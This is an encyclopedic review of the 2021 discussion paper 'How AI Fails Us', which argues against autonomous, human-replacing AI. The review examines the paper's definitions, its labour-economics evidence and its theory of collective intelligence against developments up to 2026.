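# "How AI Fails Us" (2021): the Harvard paper against autonomous, human-replacing AI

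## The paper and what it means by "actually existing AI"

*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, is a discussion paper on the aims of artificial intelligence research. It was published in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known language model. Its seven authors argue that the leading AI companies are wrong to aim for machines that work independently of people and outperform them in one field after another. They think this goal slows productivity growth, displaces workers and concentrates wealth and decision-making in few hands. They want researchers and funders to turn to "digital plurality", their name for a variety of technologies that support human cooperation.

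Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published "How AI Fails Us" jointly with the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative, in which Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics is a partner. The Harvard Kennedy School's listing is dated 14 April 2022, so citations dated 2022 refer to the same text. The paper is an argument and contains no new data. Its two charts come from earlier work in economics.

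### The authors

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, studies how automation affects wages and employment. Danielle Allen is a political theorist at Harvard, James Evans is a sociologist of knowledge at the University of Chicago, and Michael Jordan of Berkeley is one of the most prominent machine learning researchers. Kate Crawford, of the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, writes about the labour, natural resources and politics behind AI systems. Glen Weyl, an economist, and Divya Siddarth, who works on digital democracy, both gave their affiliations as Microsoft and the RadicalXChange Foundation, a nonprofit Weyl founded.

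The authors' mix of expertise matters because the argument covers both labour statistics and a theory of what intelligence is. A labour economist can show that automation has cut workers' share of income, but Jordan is better placed to tell engineers that their idea of intelligence is confused. The bibliography, however, includes Acemoglu's papers with Pascual Restrepo, Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI*, and shorter pieces by Weyl and Siddarth, but nothing by Jordan, Evans or Allen.

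The paper's authors form a broad coalition, so the text is limited to what all of them could sign. They write, "We disagree on many things", and add that each of them favours different research programmes. They attribute one of their reasons for not attacking artificial general intelligence directly to "many of us", which suggests that not all seven hold it.

Three of the seven authors (Siddarth, Crawford and Weyl) had Microsoft affiliations while Microsoft was funding OpenAI. The authors present Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as perhaps the most extreme example of the trend they oppose, and note in brackets that Microsoft employs some of them. That passage gives little support to the suspicion that the three were shielding their employer.

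### An earlier version of the idea

Weyl had made a similar case in 2020, when he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* in WIRED. The seven authors do not list that essay among their sources, but their paper depends on the distinction in the essay's title between AI as a set of beliefs about what to build and AI as a set of machines. Lanier and Weyl opened with the fear that China would win an AI race because it could collect data freely and direct resources centrally, and the later paper calls that race a false one.

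Lanier had also compared belief in AI to religion in an earlier talk, *The Myth Of AI*. He likened the translators whose text feeds translation software to labourers who believe they are building pyramids for a god but are in fact enriching an elite. "How AI Fails Us" (2021) also uses religious language, calling the hope of surpassing human abilities "eschatological", a matter of preparing for the end times.

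### The definition

"How AI Fails Us" criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", or AEAI, which it defines as "AI as currently funded, constructed, and concentrated in the economy". In summing up, it also describes the present industry as having "a centralizing aspiration towards human-surpassing, autonomous intelligence".

The phrase "actually existing AI" adapts "actually existing socialism", which distinguished the system people lived under in the Eastern Bloc from socialism in theory. The authors explain the borrowing in a footnote. They want to judge AI by what the most powerful companies fund and build, rather than by textbook definitions or free speculation about future minds. The phrase also prepares for their later comparison with Soviet planning.

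The term "actually existing AI" (AEAI) fits a little awkwardly. Critics of actually existing socialism compared its practice with its promises, whereas Siddarth and colleagues derive AEAI largely from promises, namely three statements of purpose. They acknowledge this, saying that their target "combines shared purposes and sought-after practices", and argue that visions of the future steer investment in AI. That is plausible, but it has to be checked for each company.

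From the three statements the authors read off two commitments, which they call human competition and autonomy:

| Statement quoted in 2021 | Human competition | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mission: AGI, meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", should benefit all humanity | Explicit | Explicit |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else" | Oblique: "solving" intelligence implies outdoing the human kind | Visible: the intelligence itself solves everything else |
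| Yann LeCun, Facebook AI Research: "Human-level AI" | Explicit | Least visible: inferred from his other work |

Human competition means that researchers define general intelligence by comparison with people and aim to surpass them. Autonomy means that the machine works without human input or oversight, and that its makers treat this independence as proof of its intelligence. The authors illustrate autonomy with a line from Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on a touring chess automaton. Admirers took the automaton for a "pure machine", but Poe argued that a man was hiding inside.

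The third commitment is centralization, the concentration of capital and decisions in a small group of engineers. "How AI Fails Us" calls it a practical consequence of the other two "rather than an a priori goal". If a system earns credit for the intelligence it shows on its own, the paper argues, its makers have a motive to put as many resources as possible "inside the box" and to involve as few people as possible, since every visible human contribution weakens the claim to autonomy. The paper gives the example of GPT-3, saying that Microsoft put $1 billion into its development through OpenAI in a single year, with a staff of about 150, or nearly $7 million per employee.

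OpenAI's own documents support the conclusion better than they support this mechanism. In *The OpenAI Mission*, cofounders Brockman and Sutskever explained that the company was adopting a new legal structure "in particular to raise more capital" for building AGI. The goal did attract money, but the reason they gave was that the work is expensive. They did not suggest that a small staff would make the result look more autonomous.

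If centralization is only a consequence of pursuing autonomous, human-surpassing AI, it should not appear in the definition of AEAI as an "aspiration". The difference matters for a company that wants this kind of AI and also wants power widely spread. The definition would exclude that company, while the causal claim implies that the company is wrong to think it can have both.

### What the term leaves out

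The authors reject defining AEAI as a set of tools, such as neural networks or statistical decision aids, because AI researchers worked for decades mostly with other techniques, because statisticians have long used these ones, and because a list of tools omits the labour and natural resources that AI requires. They also reject equating AEAI with all digital technology, a usage they attribute to marketing. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) has since made the same complaint at greater length. She lists game-playing programs, machine translation, recommendation systems and software that purports to spot criminals from photographs, and argues that putting them all under one name is part of the sales pitch.

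AEAI is harder to distinguish from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The authors give two reasons for not targeting AGI. First, the term describes an end state, so it misses what companies do and consume now. Second, many authors think this end state lacks a clear definition. If so, there is nothing definite to oppose, and opposing it anyway would make it seem more substantial.

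OpenAI's usage supports the second reason. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while its *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the first definition by doing office work cheaply and still fail the second. But the authors' own concept is vague in the same way, since they too define AEAI by the wish to surpass general human intelligence. The best reply on their behalf is that people can spend real money pursuing a vague goal, and that this spending can be criticized even if the goal itself can't be.

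"How AI Fails Us" objects to the goal of exceeding human abilities as fast as possible, not to the technologies themselves. It says that transformer networks (the design behind today's language models) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) have "genuine utility if applied for human empowerment". So neither the success of language models since 2021 nor the harm done by one neural network is enough to show whether the paper is right.

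"How AI Fails Us" does not always keep to this definition. It counts the effects of social media feeds that maximize engagement among the harms of AEAI, although a program that ranks posts by expected clicks is not an attempt to outperform humans at most work. It also traces decades of factory automation to robotics that grew out of an earlier "generation of AEAI". So some of the evidence in its later arguments concerns automation and optimization in general, and bears on the three laboratories only indirectly.

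### Did it fit the three laboratories in 2021?

The description of "actually existing AI" fits OpenAI best, since a single sentence of the company's mission includes both competition with humans and autonomy. But "How AI Fails Us" places Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's models, among projects that depart from the ideal of autonomy.

"How AI Fails Us" concedes more to DeepMind. It says the laboratory's practice has "often avoided a single-minded focus on human comparison", and it presents AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a model of good technology because it does something people do badly and thereby helps medical researchers. It also lists the Go program AlphaGo as an intelligence unrelated to the human kind, which seems too generous, because Google DeepMind presents victories over people as milestones. Its website introduces AlphaGo as the first program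 to defeat a Go world champion and AlphaStar as the first AI to defeat a top professional at the video game StarCraft II.

The authors give the least evidence for their case against Facebook's laboratory. They quote three words from LeCun and say, without a reference, that "autonomous AI" appears frequently throughout his work.

### Does it fit in 2026?

The leading laboratories now include Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which the paper does not discuss. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, whose motto the paper quotes, left that post in August. He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

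The paper's description of AI as competing with humans has held up well. OpenAI still posts its charter with the definition that the paper quoted. Writing for Euronews, Desmarais (2026) read a new statement of principles from OpenAI in April as a sign that the company cared less about AGI than before. That reading is hard to sustain because six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) included an automated AI researcher and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among the company's three main goals. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives a mission that doesn't measure AI against humans, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", though the laboratory elsewhere says that AI will ultimately become AGI. Meta, formerly Facebook, has raised its target from the human-level AI that LeCun spoke of. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025,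 Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that exceeds human ability.

OpenAI's position on autonomy is less clear-cut. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the planned automated researcher, due by March 2028, as working "under human supervision", while Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions. The two descriptions are compatible, because a system can work with little human input and still be under human oversight. The 2021 definition combines independence from oversight, which OpenAI rejects, with independence from input, which OpenAI measures and wants more of. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of work by AI agents) for each human workday. Over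 half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

The companies now talk about centralization much as their critics did. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that power over superintelligence should be "held in a decentralized way by people" and not by a handful of companies. In his letter, Zuckerberg distinguishes Meta from others in the industry who, he says, want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work" (quoted more fully in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*). Siddarth and colleagues had made a similar criticism of OpenAI, and had accused Meta of the same thing.

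Such statements do not refute the charge. *How AI Fails Us* does in places describe centralization as a goal, but its main claim is that centralization follows from the other two commitments, which can happen whatever a company intends. Mission statements are also easy to change. A scholar of nonprofits, writing in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filing for 2024. Better evidence is who controls the money and who makes the decisions. Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as the way to make AI cheap for everyone. That would spread the use of AI but leave control of it where it is. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but those people work for OpenAI. Altman does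 write that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to the laboratories alone, but he does not name a process that would do this.

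## The argument against building AI to match humans

"How AI Fails Us" begins its theoretical case with the usual benchmark in AI research, human parity, under which a system counts as progress when it does a task as well as people do. Siddarth and colleagues argue that an employer can use such a system in place of a person. If technology replaces people at old tasks without creating new ones, income moves from workers to the owners of machines, and output grows only a little, because the economy produces the same things somewhat more cheaply. They conclude that human parity is a poor target even for someone who cares only about growth.

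"How AI Fails Us" accepts automation where machines have a clear advantage, but criticizes the field for also pursuing it where they have none. It also argues that the goal of human parity treats today's idea of valuable work as fixed. Programming now pays well, but it would have made no sense as an occupation in the fairly recent past. Technology therefore keeps changing what a system would have to do to perform "most economically valuable work", in OpenAI's phrase. The paper's counterexample is video conferencing, which copies no human ability but still extends what people can do.

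### Evidence from before today's AI

The economic evidence comes mainly from Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish two effects of technology on work. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement happens when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. Displacement lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and reinstatement raises it. In the United States the two were in balance for forty years and out of balance for the next thirty:

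| Yearly effect on US demand for labour (total wages) | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | about zero | −0.35% |

Over the later period the imbalance reduced demand for labour by about 10%. Total wages per head grew by 2.5% a year in the earlier period and by 1.33% in the later one, but about three quarters of that slowdown came from slower productivity growth rather than from the imbalance.

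Siddarth and colleagues also blame the direction of technology for the productivity slowdown. They report that productivity growth halved after the mid-1970s and halved again from the late 1990s, falling from 2.8% to 1.3% in all but one of the rich OECD countries. Growth slowed while the displacement of workers sped up, which fits their view that automation brings small gains, but a general shortage of useful inventions would have produced the same pattern.

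The displacement figures are also indirect estimates, not counts of machines or tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the changes in each industry's labour share that the relative costs of labour and capital could not explain, and classed falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. If companies raised their prices and kept the profit, the resulting fall in labour's share would therefore also count as displacement. "How AI Fails Us" does list growing market power among the causes of labour's decline, but says that economists increasingly put automation first. It cites a further estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in US wage inequality.

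As the authors admit, none of this automation used the tools now called AI. The evidence comes from earlier machines and applies to language models only by analogy. Yet the authors write in the introduction that the present focus of AI "is already slowing productivity growth". Acemoglu, one of the seven, was more careful in *Harms of AI* (2021), which he wrote alone. He made much the same case against excessive automation but granted that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the harms were imminent or substantial.

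### The productivity valley

"How AI Fails Us" explains in a footnote why a machine that roughly equals a person would be worse than one that is much better. The footnote compares the problem to the "uncanny valley", the dip in people's liking for humanlike figures that are almost but not quite realistic. It gives no numbers.

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and could earn $16 elsewhere. Such gaps exist because labour markets are imperfect. An employer may pay above the going rate to keep good staff, for example. If a machine does an hour's work for $19, the firm saves $1 but the worker loses $4 by moving to the other job, so together they are $3 worse off. If the machine does it for $8, the firm saves $12 and the worker still loses $4, so together they are $8 better off.

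The joint gain equals the worker's alternative wage minus the cost of the machine. The valley therefore runs from $20, where the firm starts buying machines, down to $16, where the joint losses stop. Its width is the gap between the worker's current and alternative wages, and taxes on wages widen it because the firm will then buy machines at a higher price. The losses are much larger if the worker finds no other job. Even the $8 machine then causes a joint loss of $8, since the firm saves $12 and the worker loses $20.

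The argument also requires wages to be rigid. If a worker accepted a pay cut from $20 to $18, the firm would keep the worker instead of using the $19 machine. The threat of automation would then have moved $2 from the worker to the firm without wasting anything.

Siddarth and colleagues therefore conclude in the footnote that trying to surpass human capacity "focuses attention on precisely the least productive direction for research". That follows only if machines stay in the valley. The leading companies intend to go beyond parity, and Siddarth and colleagues themselves say that the field often treats parity as an intermediate step. In the example, three years with the $8 machine make up for eight years with the $19 one.

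Technologies sometimes get stuck. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese translation by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu recalls that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from it over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a badly chosen market and compatibility problems. Language models don't look stuck in this way, given that OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks of four to eight hours. A better defence of the footnote is that tasks cross the valley at different times, so a broad push towards human ability keeps some workers in it for years. The harm depends on how many workers are in the valley and for how long, and the paper estimates neither.

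In the same footnote, "How AI Fails Us" also claims that a machine well above human level "will not be a significant substitute for human labor". As stated, this is wrong. Calculating machines replaced the low-paid clerks who used to do sums by hand, as the paper notes in another footnote, and those machines were faster than any clerk. The claim does hold for improvements made after a machine has taken over a task, because they displace nobody else. Cutting the machine's cost from $8 to $7 saves another dollar without taking anyone's job, though the worker it first replaced is still $4 poorer.

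One problem is that the footnote measures the valley by performance, although the reasoning depends on cost. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. A cheap, mediocre system may therefore displace many people when an excellent but expensive one displaces none. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace people for a small saving "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. Describing his later work with Acemoglu in LMU Munich's *Automation and Polarization* (2026), Jonas Loebbing explains that firms may have automated middle-wage jobs because those were the most profitable to automate, and not only because routine work was technically easy to automate.

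### AlphaFold and the Turing trap

AlphaFold, the paper's example of a better target, started beyond human level, because computers already predicted protein shapes better than people did. Still, a good prediction partly substitutes for the work of biologists who determine protein shapes by experiment.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar case within months in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The trap is that people who lost their power would have no way to regain it. The essay puts more weight on power than "How AI Fails Us" does at this point in its argument. Indispensable workers can insist on a share of what they produce. If machines replaced them, a government could still redistribute the proceeds, but the recipients would have no leverage to stop it from changing its mind.

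Brynjolfsson also gives the clearest illustration of why replacing workers might bring only limited gains. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure but nothing like modern living standards, because most of the value created since then came from goods that did not yet exist. This reasoning applies to machines that repeat existing jobs, but it is weaker if machines can also invent, and OpenAI is trying to automate invention with its planned automated researcher.

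Siddarth and colleagues say the pursuit of human-like AI is already wasteful, whereas Brynjolfsson expects it to bring soaring productivity and worries about who will benefit. He also blames a wider range of causes. Managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to reinvent a business, and US tax law favours capital, with a top federal rate in 2021 of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Those incentives would remain even if a laboratory gave up on human parity.

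### Can anyone tell automation from augmentation?

Both arguments assume that people can distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that augments them by making them more capable. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) calls the distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". The nineteenth-century knitting frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also took away several other workers' livelihoods. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of putting robots behind the tills. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses serve the workers or the other way round.

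Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, go further and argue that automating one person's task can augment another person. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, only one of which needs a rare skill. If AI performs the skilled task, anyone can do the job. As an illustration that fits the model's conditions, suppose a specialist earns $200 a day in a trade, and two people without the skill earn $120 each elsewhere. Once AI does the skilled part, all three can work in the trade for $180 each. The specialist loses $20 a day, and the other two gain $60 each.

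London's taxi trade is their best example. Drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can find the way. Taxi drivers' pay fell, but millions of people elsewhere could start driving for Uber and Lyft. Engineers had automated a human skill, which is what Brynjolfsson warns against, but most of the people affected gained a new option for work.

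The hopeful result depends on demand. In the model, the trade can absorb all three workers without prices falling, so each stays scarce enough to be paid the full value they add. If demand for rides is limited, pay falls back towards $120. The specialist then loses $80, the newcomers gain nothing, and the benefit goes to passengers or to whoever owns the app. Agrawal and colleagues also identify a case that ends in Brynjolfsson's trap. If every worker already has the rare skill, the possibility of AI can lower pay even if no firm adopts it.

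Acemoglu has since replaced the two-way distinction with a finer one. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, divide technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
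| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, incumbents may lose | Up or down |
| Task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics | Up | Up |

In the scheme used by Acemoglu and colleagues, only the creation of new tasks is good for workers without qualification. A map that lets newcomers do a specialist's work, as happened with London taxis, levels expertise and produces both winners and losers. Acemoglu and colleagues also accept a good deal of Gonçalves's argument. They describe most of the 1.5 million jobs that Amazon created between 2000 and 2024 as closer to "more work" than to "new work", with low pay because the skills were easy to acquire. Their standard is stricter than the 2021 paper's, since a tool that makes people faster at what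 they already do is augmentation in the ordinary sense but does not count as clearly pro-worker.

Critics still find the idea too imprecise. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that a paper written to explain the term leaves its meaning unclear. From the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack in *The Economist* but calls the proposals "all too vague". The complaint is partly fair, because the five categories sort technologies by their effects, which an engineer may not be able to foresee. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that most real technologies combine several of the five.

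In a note to his essay, Brynjolfsson admits that the distinction "can be trickier in practice" and prefers broad measures, such as training and tax incentives, to rules about particular technologies. Those measures would work even if nobody could classify a design in advance. But this is an argument for changing what employers pay for labour and machines, and it doesn't show that researchers should stop aiming at human parity.

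### The labour market in 2026

Five years later, AI is widely used and the predictions can get a first check. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while unit labour costs, which are what firms pay workers per unit of output, fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless prices fell at least as fast, the labour share in those businesses, meaning the part of sales revenue that goes to workers, went down.

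Nobody yet knows how much of this AI caused. The bureau's release does not explain the changes, quarterly figures vary a lot, and manufacturing productivity hardly changed while the sector's unit labour costs rose by 2.7%. If later data linked the pattern to AI, the result for "How AI Fails Us" would be mixed, because the paper predicts a falling labour share but not fast productivity growth.

AI's effect on employment is also unclear. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs. Some white-collar occupations do show losses; Acemoglu and colleagues note a modest decline in the employment of professional translators in the United States. A general weakness in office hiring would be harder to interpret, because firms seldom record why they leave a post unfilled. Among American workers,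 42% of those who use AI at work think it will reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who don't.

To attribute such changes to AI, economists would have to separate employers who use it to replace staff from those who use it to help staff. Patents are only weak evidence of which workers are exposed. Michael Webb, whose work Agrawal and colleagues cite, found that machine learning patents often contain verbs such as "predict", "detect" and "classify", which also describe the work of relatively well-paid people. If those people are the ones exposed, the losers from AI may not be the less educated workers who lost most from earlier automation.

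Acemoglu now expects AI to replace workers slowly. In an essay translated by Huxiu, he says that AI's gains have yet to appear in the productivity statistics, and that it will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years, because whole jobs demand more reliability and generality than AI has. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise argue that an automatic system must be almost flawless, while a tool that assists an expert can be useful long before that, as a stethoscope is. Yet they also think AI will probably automate many core roles in customer service, translation, coding and medical diagnosis. The two forecasts are compatible only if most of those roles still involve some human work, or if the change takes longer than ten years.

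If AI replaces as little work as the low forecast implies, mass displacement is not the main danger of the next decade, and the harm of aiming at human parity is mostly that useful tools don't get built. The original worry about displacement returns if the forecast is too low, which looks plausible at least in software and research, where OpenAI's staff already use about three days of agents' work for each day of their own.

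Acemoglu's remedies in the July essay include equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects and a tax on digital advertising. By October 2026 his emphasis had moved to who decides the direction of AI. In a series of posts, which Gans (2026) collected and answered in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu says that people should have a democratic voice in the direction of a technology this important and that experts alone should not settle it. Gans responds to a related proposal to confine AI systems to safe domains, saying it would slow discovery and leave experimentation "in the hands of the few".

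## The argument against autonomy and central control

Siddarth and colleagues concede that matching human performance is a coherent goal, one that would suit a technical elite that wanted to depend on the rest of society as little as possible. They object more strongly to autonomy, which they think rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. People can solve problems and make plans mainly because they belong to groups that talk, teach and keep records, so a machine built to work alone would lack most of what makes people capable.

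### Intelligence as something groups have

"How AI Fails Us" cites historical evidence that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly until they had institutions for communicating and remembering. It also cites Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's psychological theory that human reasoning arose out of social exchange.

This evidence shows that individuals need a culture to become capable, but not that they must keep consulting others once they are. A mathematician who has learned from centuries of earlier work can prove something alone, and a language model trained on human writing starts with a similar inheritance. To rule out autonomous machines, Siddarth and colleagues must also claim that continuing exchange beats isolated work. They do so in a footnote, arguing that most ambitious goals require more computation than any one system has, so a system that can reach others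 should spend much of its effort on communicating with them.

Siddarth and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Believers in general intelligence often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds roughly that one general-purpose machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Siddarth and colleagues reply that such results don't account for time. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million can take a million steps if you read from the top, but only about 20 if you repeatedly halve the list. Results about what is possible don't distinguish between the two methods, because both eventually find the name. Within any finite time, different designs may be far better at different tasks.

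*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction. This works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. Some theorists still define a universal score by adding up an agent's results in every environment, each multiplied by a weight that somebody has to choose. Suppose the ant's method scores 10 in the desert and 1 in the forest, while following landmarks scores 2 and 9. The ant's method wins by 9.1 to 2.7 if the desert gets 90% of the weight, but loses by 8.3 to 1.9 if the forest does.

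Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a drawback of this view. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then so does every surviving species, and calling something intelligent explains nothing.

The argument from finite time also has a gap. It shows that no single method is best at everything, but one system can choose among methods. A language model that has to search a long list can write the halving program and run it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On the testing organization METR's largely software-based tasks, that length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026),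 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the doubling time robust but the task lengths less certain. A systematic error in the human times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

The same models are still uneven in ability. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So "How AI Fails Us" was right that ability isn't one uniform quantity, but general-purpose systems have still improved quickly at long tasks.

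### The footnote about course schedules

Siddarth and colleagues argue that even familiar problems can quickly exceed the limits of computation. They write that just defining one's preferences over university course schedules for a semester takes more space than all the computers on the planet have.

This is wrong for realistic schedules. There are about 19.6 billion ways to choose 5 courses out of 300, and a complete ranking of them takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The claim is true only if a schedule may contain any number of courses, from none to all 300, which is unrealistic. That would allow 2^300 schedules, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

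The footnote cites Budish and Kessler's *Bringing Real Market Participants' Real Preferences into the Lab* (2016), which puts the number of possible schedules at the Wharton business school at perhaps hundreds of millions. Each of the 132 student volunteers scored individual courses from 1 to 100, rather than ranking every schedule, and could add or subtract points for pairs that went well or badly together. The computer gave everyone a nearly equal budget of artificial money, searched for prices at which demand would roughly match the seats, and bought each student the best schedule they could afford. Budish and Kessler note that the computer never has to write out anyone's full ranking either.

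Students often reported their preferences inaccurately, which did real harm to the results, but the system still did modestly better than Wharton's existing auction. The school adopted the system in 2013, and the share of students who thought courses were allocated fairly rose from 28% to 65%.

The study supports the footnote's conclusion more than its arithmetic, because the difficulty was eliciting people's preferences, not storing them. No amount of computing in isolation can do that. Yet the successful system used a central computer to solve an optimization problem, and students found it rather opaque. A planner can evidently do well on a limited problem if the people affected supply the information.

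### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. Siddarth and colleagues think autonomous systems with ambitious goals are especially vulnerable to this problem, and their main present-day example is social media. Platforms maximize clicks and other signs of engagement because these are easy to count, which increases outrage. Siddarth and colleagues also write, without citing a source, that Facebook's use of such measures helped fuel genocide in Myanmar.

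Siddarth and colleagues argue that turning a complicated question into a number to maximize does damage of its own, whatever the system's owner wants. The profit motive alone doesn't explain the damage, they say, because engagement is a poor guide even to profit. Suppose an angry post gets four more clicks per hundred readers than a calm one, at 10 cents a click, but drives away two of those readers, who would each have brought in $20. The platform gains 40 cents in clicks and loses $40 in future revenue.

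That answers the objection about profit, but it isn't yet an argument against autonomy, because a human editor with a bonus for clicks would choose the angry post too. The paper's historical examples also involved people following bad measures. They include vast cities that nobody wanted to live in and mass deaths after officials miscalculated crop yields.

Autonomy makes the problem worse by delaying correction. An editor who reads complaints every week can abandon a bad measure after a week, while a system left unsupervised for a year keeps optimizing it all year. Siddarth and colleagues therefore recommend limited systems that stay in close contact with people. They give credit to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with humans, and they point out that this makes the machines much less autonomous.

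### Ten thousand agents

AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, now work in large groups. Their results provide evidence about the social view of intelligence that did not exist in 2021. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. At first, this appears to refute the case against autonomy.

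However, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a collaborative process. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens (fragments of words) they wrote. Staff gave competing versions of the question to separate groups of agents, encouraged them to try different approaches and passed the most useful insights between groups. The agents could also draw on earlier mathematics by reading a stored copy of the internet. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the general approach of applying a smooth outside force to the fluid came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

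This fits the idea that intelligence depends on exchange, but OpenAI reports no comparison with agents that used the same computing power and never communicated. Researchers have made that comparison on shorter problems, with poor results for exchange. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a 2026 study of small language models, three agents debated for three rounds and beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points wherever there was room to improve. That advantage disappeared when the single agent answered nine times and took a majority vote. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one agent did as well as a debate, or better, once each side had at least 500 tokens for thinking. *PACE* (2026), which compares such studies, adds that on coding tasks, coordination overhead and the spread of errors hold teams back when one agent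 is already capable.

These results may not hold for long proofs, which agents can divide among themselves. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also offers some support for pluralism, since mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical agents overturned only 43%.

James Evans, who co-wrote "How AI Fails Us" with six others, has since looked for social processes inside single models. He worked on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which examined models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Across 8,262 problems, these models produced self-questioning and changes of perspective far more often than ordinary models. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature of a small model associated with conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose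 from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, models rewarded only for correct and properly formatted answers began to generate arguments against their own reasoning.

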